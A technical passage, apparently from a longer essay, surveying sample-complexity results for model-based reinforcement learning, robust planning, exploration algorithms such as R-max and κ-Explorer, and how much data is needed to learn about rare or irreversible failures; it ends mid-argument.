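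This result took about twenty years to reach. Agarwal and colleagues list a 1999 rate from Kearns and Singh that grows with the seventh power of the horizon. In 2013, Azar and colleagues proved a rate that grows with the third power, but only for very small losses, up to 0.45 in the example. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers losses up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, or 4.47 in the example. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2020) extends the rate to sample sizes as small as about $SA/(1-\gamma)$.

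The gap between the number of samples needed for a good plan and for an accurate transition table grows with the number of states. In a process with a million states, a near-optimal plan still takes 8,000 samples per state-action pair, before constants and logarithms. With 8,000 samples, at least 992,000 of the million entries in the estimated row are zero. If the true row is spread evenly, the estimate's L1 error is at least 1.98 out of a possible 2, yet the plan made from such estimates can still be close to optimal.

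This weakens the first part of Cohen and Hutter's objection. A near-optimal plan requires only that the estimates get the average value of the next state right. Uniform accuracy looked necessary because the proof using the simulation lemma relies on it.

This does not mean the planner can skip the failure states, because the theorem assumes the same number of samples at every state-action pair, including waiting while Broken. Jamieson also gives a matching lower bound, showing that on one family of decision processes any method needs a total of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. No method can therefore be guaranteed to learn from fewer in general. In a particular process, however, some of those samples may be useless, as samples of the Broken machine are to the operator.

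### Robust plans and the radius of the set

These rates are for planners who trust their estimates. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how robustness changes the number of samples needed. The generative model samples from a nominal kernel, and each row of that kernel has an uncertainty set around it with a radius $\sigma$ fixed in advance. The planner puts balls of that radius around his estimates and runs robust dynamic programming to find a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The best earlier upper bound on the number of samples grew with $S^2$, which left open whether robust planning requires an accurate estimate of the whole transition table.

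With total variation balls, it does not. Shi and colleagues prove that the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\, \sigma\}\, \varepsilon^2},$$

again up to logarithms, and they prove a matching lower bound. For a radius up to $1-\gamma$, which is 0.05 in the example, the rate is the same as for ordinary planning. Beyond that it falls as the radius grows. For a loss of 1 it is 3.2 million at $\sigma = 0.05$, 1.6 million at 0.1 and 320,000 at 0.5.

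A planner who guards against more needs less data because a large radius makes all states similar in value, so errors about which state comes next do less harm. At $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, nature can send the process to its worst state half the time, whatever the planner does. Shi and colleagues show that the gap between the best and worst robust values is at most $1/(\gamma \max\{1-\gamma, \sigma\})$, which is 2.1 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

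The reduction in samples therefore depends on measuring the loss in absolute terms. A loss of 1 is 5% of the largest possible value in the ordinary problem, but nearly half of the 2.1 gap at $\sigma = 0.5$. By the same formula, keeping the loss to 5% of that gap requires about 29 million samples, nine times as many as the ordinary planner needs to keep his loss to 5% of the largest possible value.

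The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Shi and colleagues also study balls in the chi-square divergence,

$$\sum_{s'} \frac{\left(p(s') - p_0(s')\right)^2}{p_0(s')},$$

where $p_0$ is the nominal distribution over next states and $p$ is the candidate. Their upper bound is of order $SA(1+\sigma)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. At a radius of about 1 this is the true rate, and it exceeds the ordinary one by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 in the example. At very large radii the requirement grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

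The machine example shows how rare events can require many samples under such a set. If the nominal risk of fast running is $q$, a chi-square ball of radius $\sigma$ allows the risk to rise by up to $\sqrt{\sigma q(1-q)}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $q = 0.0001$, the worst-case risk is about 0.0101, a hundred times the nominal risk, and the value of fast running is 16.78. If the operator estimates $q$ as 0, the worst-case risk is also 0, and he values fast running at 20. So an error of 0.0001 in $q$ changes his valuation by more than 3. To correct it, he has to see a breakdown, which takes 10,000 samples on average. With a total variation ball, the same error shifts the worst-case risk by only 0.0001.

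Shi and colleagues extend their results to a fixed historical dataset in which every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\mu_{\min}$ of the records. In this setting, $1/\mu_{\min}$ replaces $SA$ in the rates. If the rarest pair accounts for one record in a million, limiting the loss to 1 with a small total variation radius takes 8 billion records instead of 3.2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem gives no guarantee if any pair is missing from the data.

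In all these guarantees, a failure counts only as lost reward. Fast running is worth 20 without risk and 19 with a failure risk of 0.0028 per step, so a planner who tolerates a loss of 1 may overlook that risk, and would then break a machine about every 360 steps. Anyone who cares about how often failures happen, as well as average reward, wants a limit on their probability.

### What a record without failures shows

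If running fast breaks the machine with probability $p$, then $n$ fast steps pass without a breakdown with probability $(1-p)^n$. An operator who has seen no breakdown can reject any value of $p$ that would have made such a record unlikely. At the 95% level he rejects every $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is below 0.05. That leaves an upper limit of

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

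Fast running is the better choice if $p$ is below about 0.035. To rule out a higher $p$, the operator needs 84 fast steps without a breakdown. A machine with a true risk of 0.05 gets through 84 fast steps 1.3% of the time, so a machine that should run slow rarely passes the test.

An uncertainty set based on $D(\hat{p}\,\|\,p)$, which allows for unseen failures, gives the same limit. With a threshold of $3/n$, the set contains exactly the risks up to about 0.035 after 84 failure-free steps. The robust planner switches to fast running as soon as the data justify it, even though no failure has occurred.

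However, good machines often fail this test. The operator should clearly run a machine with a true risk of 0.01 fast, but such a machine survives 84 fast steps only 43% of the time. If he extends the test to 134 fast steps and allows one breakdown, he can still rule out risks above 0.035, and the machine with a risk of 0.01 passes 61% of the time. Testing real machines this way breaks some of them.

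A plant with many actions needs somewhat longer tests. If the limit of 0.035 must hold for 400 state-action pairs at once with 95% confidence, the union bound replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 8000$, or 9.0. Each pair then needs 252 failure-free samples, about 100,000 in all. A table accurate to the equivalent L1 error of 0.07 would take about 32,000 samples per pair. Showing that one kind of outcome is rare takes far fewer samples than learning the probabilities of all the others.

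When the tolerable risk is very small, even this limited demonstration becomes impractical. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times the human one.

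Ruling out more frequent failures takes less failure-free data. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without a reported injury or crash would be enough to show rates no higher than these.

Kalra and Paddock also consider the harder task of estimating the death rate to within 20%. If the true rate equals the human one, this takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. About 96 deaths would be expected over that distance. The relative precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed, so the same formula gives about 96 breakdowns for the machine.

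So Cohen and Hutter are right about precise estimates of failure probabilities, which do require failures, and usually dozens of them. They are wrong if they mean that an upper limit requires them too. A robust planner may need only the upper limit, and it comes from successes. (For a risk as small as that of a fatal crash, it takes an enormous number of them.)

These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial and ignore everything else known about the car. In a message headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions that support confidence in it beforehand. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much safe driving adds to that confidence. Without prior knowledge, 20 steps without a failure would only rule out risks above 0.14. But suppose the operator is already 90% sure that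 the design makes running fast riskless, and thinks the risk is 0.05 otherwise. After the same 20 steps, he should put the chance that the risk is 0.05 at 3.8%. If he had been only 50% sure at the start, that chance would still be 26%. The conclusion depends heavily on the starting point, and the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Why no sample proves a transition impossible

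The limit $3/n$ falls as the number of clean steps grows, but it never reaches zero. However long the clean record is, it would still be likely if the risk of breakage were small enough, so no amount of data can show that fast running never breaks the machine.

For discounted values this hardly matters, since a risk of one in a billion lowers the value of fast running by less than a millionth. But if the operator runs the machine fast forever, the probability that it ever breaks is 0 if $p = 0$ and 1 if $p$ is one in a billion. He cannot get this probability from samples alone, because even a tiny error in the kernel can change it from 0 to 1.

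This is a standard problem in statistical model checking, which uses simulated runs to estimate probabilities, such as the probability of ever reaching a certain set of states. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes how it arises when a simulated run keeps circling through the same few states. The run may be unable to leave them, or there may be a way out that it has not yet taken. Whether it can still reach its goal depends on which of these is true.

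Their solution is to assume a known number $p_{\min}$ such that every transition with a non-zero probability has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If there is a way out through some state-action pair, then $n$ samples of that pair miss it with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

The rule of three uses the same calculation, but the conclusion here is stronger. If the operator knows that fast running either never breaks the machine or breaks it with a probability of at least 5% per step, then after 59 steps without a breakdown he can conclude at the 95% level that it is riskless. With a $p_{\min}$ of 0.001, he needs 2,995 such steps.

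Ashok and colleagues argue that the assumption is fairly mild in practice. For example, chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and for systems written in a modelling language, the smallest probability can be read from the code. The assumption is harder to defend for failures nobody has seen. An operator who has never experienced a breakdown has little reason to believe that breakdowns either happen at least one time in a thousand or never happen.

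The alternative is to know something about the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on each of 16 model-checking problems, with and without the number of different next states for each state-action pair. They measured the width of the resulting interval for the probability of reaching the goal. Given only $p_{\min}$, the algorithm got the width below 0.1 on six problems and made no progress on five. When it was also given the number of next states, the width was below 0.1 on all 16 problems and below 0.01 on all but one. On a model of a wireless network, the added information reduced the width from 0.87 to 0.

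But the operator can know how many next states an action has without knowing which states they are. If he knows that fast running has two possible outcomes and has seen only one, he has to keep sampling until the other happens to find out what it is. The objection therefore still applies unless he also knows that the other outcome is Broken.

### Learning intervals on a known graph

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* assumes that the planner is given which transitions have probability 0, which have probability 1 and which lie in between. Each uncertain transition starts with an interval from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$, for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The planner collects data, updates the intervals and computes a robust policy from them. It can stop whenever the policy's worst-case performance is good enough.

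The planner does not need a value of $p_{\min}$, because the graph already specifies which transitions are possible. The planner can also guard against a failure before seeing one. If the graph includes a transition from Working to Broken under fast running, that transition has an interval from the start, and nature can give it positive probability.

The paper compares two ways of updating the intervals. One uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin on either side of the estimate, guaranteeing that the true process lies within all the intervals with a chosen probability. The margins shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the data, so they are wider than necessary for rare events. After 84 fast steps without a failure, a 95% margin for this one transition is 0.148, while the rule of three gives 0.035. The operator would need about 1,500 steps to reduce the margin to 0.035.

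The other way treats the starting interval as if it rested on $m$ earlier observations. After $N$ samples of a pair, $k$ of which followed the transition in question, an interval from $\underline{p}$ to $\overline{p}$ becomes

$$\left[ \frac{m\,\underline{p} + k}{m+N},\; \frac{m\,\overline{p} + k}{m+N} \right].$$

These are linearly updating intervals. In the full method, $m$ is itself a range, so an interval can widen again if new data conflict with it. This is useful when the process changes over time, which Hoeffding's inequality does not cover because it assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution.

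The choice of $m$ determines how cautious the planner is about failures that are absent from the data. If the interval's upper end starts close to 1 and no breakdowns occur in $N$ steps, the new upper end is about $m/(m+N)$. At $m = 3$ and 84 steps this is 0.034, close to the rule of three. At $m = 1$ the upper end falls much faster, reaching 0.048 after 20 steps without a breakdown. This already excludes a true risk of 0.05, although 20 steps without a breakdown are not unusual at that risk. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses the same intervals and acknowledges that they don't guarantee that the learned model includes the true process. It reports that in experiments they have been tighter than the alternatives and still sound.

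The graph has to be right about safe actions as well as dangerous ones. If it wrongly includes a transition from slow running to breakdown, the interval for that transition has a positive lower end, which the update keeps positive after any amount of failure-free data. Under every kernel in the set, the machine is then certain to break eventually, even if the operator always runs it slow. For a discounted plan, he can make the lower end small enough to ignore. But if he wants to know whether the machine will ever break, he has to know before sampling that slow running cannot break it.

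## How an acting agent gathers data on every state and action

Without a generative model, the operator has to get the machine into a state before he can try an action there, and each action affects which states he sees next. He therefore has to plan how to collect data on every state-action pair before he has the transition kernel he would like to plan with.

### Getting to remote states

Suppose a row of $k$ states leads away from a starting state. In every state, one action moves the agent one place along the row and the other sends it back to the start. In the last state, both actions send it back. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin reaches the last state only when it happens to advance $k$ times in succession. Let $E_k$ be the average number of steps this takes. The agent first has to reach the state before the last, which takes $E_{k-1}$ steps on average. One more step takes it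 to the end or, half the time, back to the start, where it begins again. So

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_k, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E_k = 2^{k+1} - 2.$$

With $k = 20$ this is about 2.1 million steps, and with $k = 40$ it is 2.2 trillion.

An agent that plans its trips needs far fewer steps. Suppose it must try every action 100 times in the row with $k = 20$. Trying the return action $j$ places from the start takes $j+1$ steps, including the journey, which adds up to 210 steps for the start and the next 19 places. Each of the two actions in the last state takes 21 steps. The agent tries the advancing actions on the way, so it can try everything once in 252 steps and 100 times in 25,200. The coin-tossing agent needs at least 200 visits to the last state, which take about 419 million steps.

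Practitioners nevertheless often rely on random exploration. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues wrote in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that essentially all the standard algorithms in practical use explored by simple randomisation or a variant of it, which required a very large number of samples.

Efficient exploration looks less attractive, though, if the last state is a failure. The coin-tossing agent fails about once in two million steps, while the planning agent fails 200 times in 25,200 steps. An efficient explorer quickly reaches states that random behaviour seldom reaches, and the designers may want it to avoid some of them.

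### Optimism about untried actions

Two algorithms from 2002 let an agent explore efficiently without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. Both count the agent's visits to each part of the process and treat that part as "known" once its count is high enough.

In Kearns and Singh's (2002) E3 algorithm ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), an agent in an unknown state takes the action it has tried least often there. The state becomes known once the agent has tried each action $m$ times. From a known state, the agent makes two plans, using a model in which a single extra state represents all unknown states. One plan maximizes reward within the known states. The other maximizes the chance of reaching the extra state within a limited time. If that chance is appreciable, the agent follows the second plan and collects new data. Otherwise, no policy can gain much from the unknown states, so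 the agent can follow the first plan.

R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. The agent assumes that any unknown state-action pair, meaning one it has tried fewer than $m$ times, leads to the highest possible reward at every step from then on. It plans with this optimistic model and acts on the plan, replacing the assumption with its estimates once a pair reaches $m$ tries. If the plan leads to unknown pairs with appreciable probability, the agent soon gathers new data on them. Otherwise, the plan almost always uses known pairs, so its predicted value is roughly right. The optimistic model hardly ever undervalues a policy, so a plan that is best in the model and has a roughly correct predicted value must be nearly optimal. Each of the $SA$ pairs becomes known after $m$ tries, so the agent can try unknown pairs at most $mSA$ times.

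In the machine example, the highest reward is 1 per step, so an unknown pair starts with a value of 20. Let $m$ be 100, and suppose the agent already knows slow running. While fast running is unknown, the agent values it at 20 and a slow step at $0.6 + 0.95 \times 20 = 19.6$, so it runs the machine fast until it has done so 100 times or the machine breaks. At a risk of 0.05 per step, the machine has a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 fast steps.

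Here the agent breaks the machine by trying something it doesn't understand, but it may also break the machine knowingly. Suppose the only actions on a working machine are to run it slow or to hit it with a hammer, which earns nothing and certainly breaks it. The agent knows this but has never waited beside a broken machine. Running slow forever is worth 12. The agent gives the untested Broken state a value of 20, so it values the hammer at $0 + 0.95 \times 20 = 19$ and uses it. A robust planner with the same knowledge allows for the possibility that a broken machine never earns anything, so it values the hammer at 0 and runs the machine slow.

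So an agent exploring this way does on purpose what Cohen and Hutter say uniform knowledge requires. It assigns the maximum possible value to any failure state that is untested and within reach. If the agent can recover from failures, it stops seeking out the state once it has tried each action there $m$ times. If it can't recover, it never gets to use what it has learned. R-max also stops short of uniform accuracy when an unknown state-action pair is so far away that even the maximum reward would not justify going there.

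### Going where the estimates are worst

E3 and R-max explore for the sake of reward. A more direct approach is to make the model's largest error the quantity that the agent tries to reduce. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* does this with $W_n$, the largest L1 error over all pairs after $n$ steps. How fast the error at a pair falls depends on how random its outcomes are. Tarbouriech and his co-authors measure this by the pair's transitional noise,

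$$\nu(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}} \sum_{s'} \sqrt{P(s' \mid s,a)\left(1 - P(s' \mid s,a)\right)}.$$

Each square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable, whether the next state is $s'$. The noise is 0 for a pair with only one possible outcome and never exceeds 1. After $T$ visits, Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, bounds the error at the pair by something of order

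$$\frac{\sqrt{S}\,\nu(s,a)}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{S}{T},$$

up to logarithms. (The paper prints the bound without the $\sqrt{S}$, which the sum over next states seems to require. The factor is the same for every pair, so it hardly affects where the agent should go.) The error at a pair with no noise falls as $1/T$, and at a noisy pair it falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

If the agent could move freely between pairs, it would reduce the largest error fastest by visiting each pair in proportion to $\nu^2$. To reduce the average error fastest, it would visit them in proportion to $\nu^{2/3}$, which spreads the visits much more evenly. This lessens a drawback that Tarbouriech and his co-authors see in the worst-case objective, which is that the agent wastes time on a noisy but unimportant pair. Researchers call such a pair a noisy TV, after a television showing random static. Suppose that in a process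 with 100 states and 400 pairs, one pair leads to all 100 states with equal probability, and each of the others leads to one state with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01. An agent minimising the largest error spends 86% of its time on the noisy pair, compared with about 3% for an agent minimising the average.

Rare failures have the opposite problem. A pair with a breakdown risk of 0.001 has little noise because its outcome is nearly always the same. For pairs with two outcomes, $\nu^2$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so this pair gets about one visit for every 250 to a pair with even odds. That division is sensible if an error of 0.001 matters equally everywhere, but an operator who cares about breakdowns would not call an estimate of 0 accurate, even though it is off by only 0.001.

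In practice, the agent can't move freely and doesn't know the noise or the kernel. The paper's algorithm, FW-MODEST, works in episodes to handle this.

1. From the counts so far, the agent estimates the kernel, puts a confidence interval around each probability, and calculates an upper limit on the noise at each pair.
2. It works out how much one more visit to each pair would reduce its bound on the error, and treats that amount as the reward for visiting the pair.
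3. It solves a linear program for the long-run pattern of visits that earns the most of this reward. The program may pick any kernel within the confidence intervals, so the agent is optimistic about where it can get to. Every pair must receive at least a share $\eta$ of the visits.
4. It turns the pattern into a policy. In each state, it takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the planned visits to the state.
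5. It follows this policy for $3k^2 - 3k + 1$ steps in episode $k$, adds the new transitions to its counts, and starts again.

The episode lengths are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, so the first $k$ episodes take $k^3$ steps in total. "FW" stands for Frank-Wolfe, a method that minimises a smooth function by repeatedly solving a linear approximation to it. A maximum over pairs is not smooth, so the algorithm replaces it with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which can exceed the maximum by up to $\ln SA$.

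$W_n$ provably falls as the sum of a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a term proportional to $n^{-5/6}$, which shrinks faster. The constant in front of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the best that any pattern of visits could achieve, plus $\ln SA$ for the smoothing, which is 6.0 with 400 pairs. In the television example, the best achievable constant is 1.07 if travel between states is ignored, so smoothing adds more than five times the quantity the agent is trying to minimise. The paper notes this bias, and that the $n^{-5/6}$ term can dominate the total even for fairly large $n$.

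### What ergodicity assumes about failure

The guarantee for FW-MODEST assumes that the process is ergodic, which usually means that every stationary policy (one that doesn't change over time) keeps returning to every state. The assumption is needed because an agent that can no longer reach a state-action pair can't further reduce its error there.

The machine is not ergodic, because it can never leave Broken. A machine that mechanics always repair would not be ergodic either if running it slowly never broke it, because an agent that always ran it slowly would never visit Broken. In an ergodic process, no failure is permanent and no stationary policy can avoid failure forever. A robust planner could make failures less frequent but could not prevent them.

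A weaker condition is that the process is communicating, meaning that for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. The row of 20 states is communicating because the agent can get from any state to any other in at most 20 steps on average. It is not ergodic, because an agent that always chooses the return action never leaves the start. *Active Model Estimation* offers a second algorithm that needs only this weaker condition. The algorithm rewards the agent for spreading its visits widely, with extra weight on noisy state-action pairs. On simple test problems, it beat FW-MODEST when samples were few and performed about as well when they were plentiful, but no theorem connects its objective to the model's error.

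If a machine can be repaired and never breaks when run slowly, it satisfies the weaker condition. Its operator can at least learn about failures and then stop causing them. The permanently broken machine satisfies neither condition.

### Reducing the worst error with κ-Explorer

*κ-Explorer* replaces the logarithm of exponentials with a family of smooth objectives that approach the worst case. Its first version measures the error at a pair by the sum of squared differences between estimated and true probabilities. After $T$ visits, the average of this sum is $c/T$, where

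$$c(s,a) = 1 - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)^2$$

measures how hard the pair is to estimate. It is 0.095 for fast running at a risk of 0.05, and 0.99 for the television. If $d(s,a)$ is the share of its steps that the agent spends at a pair, the worst-case objective is to minimise the largest ratio $c/d$. *κ-Explorer* instead maximises

$$U_\kappa(d) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{c(s,a)^\kappa}{1-\kappa}\, d(s,a)^{1-\kappa}$$

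for $\kappa > 1$, with $\sum c \log d$ taking its place at $\kappa = 1$. The gain from slightly more time at a pair is $(c/d)^\kappa$, and the algorithm uses this as the reward for going there. If one pair has twice the ratio of another, its reward is twice as high at $\kappa = 1$ and 1,024 times as high at $\kappa = 10$. A large $\kappa$ therefore sends the agent after whichever pair is currently worst.

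A revised version uses L1 error again and shows how large $\kappa$ has to be. If the agent visits every pair at least once in 2,000 steps, a $\kappa$ of about 80 brings the worst-case measure within roughly 22% of the best achievable, plus an error term. This term shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

If error is measured by squared differences, the agent should spend 11% of its time on the noisy TV instead of 86%. But the planning guarantees in the earlier sections are for L1 error, which can be up to $\sqrt{S}$ times the square root of the summed squares, or ten times with 100 states.

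The algorithm otherwise proceeds much as FW-MODEST does, with confidence intervals and optimistic planning. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs*, simplify it. Their agent starts with a prior distribution over each row of the kernel, equivalent to a few imaginary observations of every next state. The uncertainty that remains about a row then has a simple formula,

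$$V_t(s,a) = \frac{c_t(s,a)}{\beta_t(s,a) + 1},$$

where $c_t$ is the difficulty $c$ calculated from the current estimates and $\beta_t$ is the number of real and imaginary observations of the pair. The agent takes $V_t^\kappa$ as its reward and plans with its average estimate of the kernel, so it needs no confidence intervals.

They tested the method on three small problems. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum by applying torque. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill, and in Taxi, it drives a cab around a grid.

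| Problem | State-action pairs | Most steps allowed | Steps per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 500 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Mountain Car | 336 | 300,000 | 893 |
| Taxi | 2,400 | 100,000 | 42 |

Gu and colleagues ran each method with 20 random seeds and compared theirs with random action, FW-MODEST's smoothed objective and three methods that spread visits widely or match them to a target. At the larger budgets, their agent had a lower worst-case error than all the others in every problem, for every $\kappa$ they tried between 1 and 100. A larger $\kappa$ was not always better. In Pendulum, the hardest states to revisit are those where the pendulum is nearly upright and moving slowly. Gu and colleagues suggest that a very large $\kappa$ may make the agent use the strongest torques to reach these states, so that it neglects gentler ones on the way.

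These tests show that planned exploration reduces the worst error faster than the alternatives, but not that it makes the error small enough for planning. For 100 states, the general bound in the previous section requires about 15,700 samples per pair to get the L1 error below 0.1, about 80 times the Pendulum budget. The pendulum may need far fewer because each action leads to only a few next states, but the general bound doesn't show this. The tests also don't include any failure that the agent can't recover from. When the pendulum falls, for example, the agent can swing it up again.

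The theory behind both versions requires this kind of recovery. *κ-Explorer* considers only patterns of visits that give every pair at least a share $2\eta$ of the agent's time. Its revised version shows that such patterns exist if the process is communicating, and its convergence proof also assumes that the process settles into its long-run behaviour at a minimum speed under every policy. Gu and colleagues also assume a communicating process, and that a small change in the kernel causes only a proportionally small change in how a policy divides its time. The machine violates this last assumption, because even the smallest risk of breaking under slow running raises the long-run share of time it spends Broken from 0 to 1.

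Because of the imaginary observations, an agent whose machine has broken down permanently always gives it some chance of recovering, however long the agent waits. With half an imaginary observation of each outcome, a standard choice, the agent starts out believing that a broken machine has an even chance of working again at the next step. After 99 steps of waiting, it still puts this chance at 0.5%.

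### Exploring before the reward is known

Some methods don't require that the agent can reach every state. Jin and colleagues study reward-free exploration, in which the agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to find a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. This suits engineers who adjust the reward by trial and error and don't want to collect new data each time.

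The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and returns to a starting state after each episode. For the operator, this amounts to supplying a new machine every $H$ steps. With this supply of machines, reward-free exploration does not require ergodicity, since the process need not return to every state by itself.

Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. The agent needs data only on significant states. Suppose it knows nothing about the others. Being wrong about a state can cost at most $H$, the highest total reward in an episode. Any policy reaches an insignificant state at a given step with probability below $\delta$. Adding up over $S$ states and $H$ steps, the agent's ignorance costs less than

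$$S \times H \times \delta \times H = SH^2\delta.$$

With their threshold of $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, this is half of the permitted loss $\varepsilon$, which leaves the other half for errors in the significant states.

For each state and each step, the agent uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that are good at reaching that state at that step, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It then changes these policies so that they choose actions at random once the agent reaches the target state. To collect data, it runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection and records what happens. Every action in every significant state appears in the data with at least $1/(2SAH)$ of the highest frequency that any policy could achieve. With $S = 100$ states, $A = 4$ actions and $H = 20$ steps, that fraction is 1/16,000.

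If one of the states is Broken, part of this procedure is learning to break the machine by a given step. An agent that always runs the machine fast, with a 0.05 risk of breaking it at each step, has broken it within 20 steps 64% of the time, so Broken is significant by any reasonable standard. At some point the agent deliberately tries to reach each significant failure state, rather than only meeting failures by chance.

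The number of episodes that this takes grows with $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithms and a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which left a gap of $H^3$. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settle the question for processes whose kernel may differ from step to step. They prove a lower bound of order

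$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues from 2021 already matches up to logarithms. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a permitted loss of 0.2, or 1% of the largest possible reward, the formula gives 8 billion episodes before constants. An agent can also run R-max without rewards to cover the whole state space, but Ridel and Cohen put its cost at order $H^{11}S^2A/\varepsilon^3$, which is about $10^{21}$ here.

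If the agent knows the reward in advance, or knows that it will come from a limited list, the rate drops to $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, or 80 million episodes in the example. This removes a factor of $S$, the same factor that separated an accurate table from a good plan in the previous section. An operator who knows his rewards can ignore the colours of the warning lights, but if somebody may later attach rewards to the colours, he has to learn how often each colour follows each action. Uniform accuracy is therefore the right target for a planner who doesn't yet know the rewards, but one who already knows what counts as failure doesn't need it.

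Ridel and Cohen give a neat argument that one policy can cover everything. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is at a pair at step $h$, and let $\mu^*$ be the pattern of visits that maximises the sum of $\log \mu_h(s,a)$ over all pairs and steps. Shifting $\mu^*$ slightly towards the visits of any other policy $\pi$ can't increase the sum, which means that

$$\sum_{s,a,h} \frac{\mu^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu^*_h(s,a)} \le SAH.$$

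No term in this sum can exceed the total, so $\mu^*$ gives every state-action pair at least $1/(SAH)$ of the highest frequency that any policy could give it. This is twice the share that Jin and colleagues guarantee. The logarithm also appears in *κ-Explorer* at $\kappa = 1$. Finding $\mu^*$ exactly requires knowing the transition kernel, so Ridel and Cohen's algorithm learns an approximation of $\mu^*$.

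### Whether a rare disaster can be ignored

The notion of significance seems to partly answer Cohen and Hutter. An agent can find a nearly optimal plan without observing every failure state, because it can leave out those that no policy is likely to reach. This exempts only failures that the agent could hardly bring about even by trying. A state that is rare under every sensible policy is still significant if a reckless policy reaches it easily. In the row of 20 states, for example, random action hardly ever reaches the last state, but an agent that always advances reaches it every time, so that state is significant.

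The exemption also depends on the episodes being finite. *Active Model Estimation* notes that many states are often irrelevant when the horizon is finite. If the agent acts forever, even a tiny constant chance of reaching a state at each step makes it certain that the agent will eventually visit it, as happens with a machine that always runs fast.

Even within a single episode, the argument relies on rewards lying between 0 and 1. In the example with 100 states and a permitted loss of 0.2, the threshold $\delta$ is a probability of one in 400,000 per step. A state whose probability is just below the threshold at all 20 steps comes up in at most one episode in 20,000. Since each step's reward is at most 1, the agent can lose at most 20 in such an episode by ignoring that state, so the average loss is at most 0.001 per episode.

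Suppose instead that the state is a disaster that loses the agent a million units of reward. If it happens in one episode in 20,000, the average loss is 50 per episode, more than twice what the agent can earn in a perfect one. To apply the theorem, the planner has to divide all rewards by about a million so that this loss fits the scale from 0 to 1. A loss of 0.2 in the original units then becomes 0.0000002. The threshold for ignoring a state falls from one in 400,000 to one in 400 billion, and the disaster becomes significant again. The number of episodes grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it rises by a factor of a trillion, to $8 \times 10^{21}$.

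Rarity alone doesn't justify leaving a state out of the model. Before seeing the state, the planner must also set a limit on how bad it could be. If that limit is high enough to cover a real disaster, the state counts as one the agent must visit, and this requires far more episodes than the planner could run.

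## When a failure cannot be undone

With the exploration methods in the previous section, the agent can always recover from a failure, because either some policy leads out of every state or the environment resets at the start of each episode. Once the machine is Broken, no policy can repair it and it is never reset. An operator who has only one machine therefore can't collect data on everything that might go wrong with it, even if he is willing to break it.

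### Two traps in one lifetime

Suppose the machine has two traps. It can seize or burn out, and both are permanent. In either case a warning light is on at first, and at the next step it stays on or goes out. The operator doesn't know which, and the light may behave differently on a seized machine than on a burnt-out one.

The machine can enter only one of the traps, because it can't leave the first to get to the second. Say it seizes. The operator can then watch the light on a seized machine, but he has no data on a burnt-out one. Take two kernels that differ only there. Under $P$ the light of a burnt-out machine stays on, and under $Q$ it goes out. These distributions don't overlap, so the L1 distance between them is $|1-0| + |0-1| = 2$. For any estimate $\hat{P}$ of this row, the triangle inequality gives

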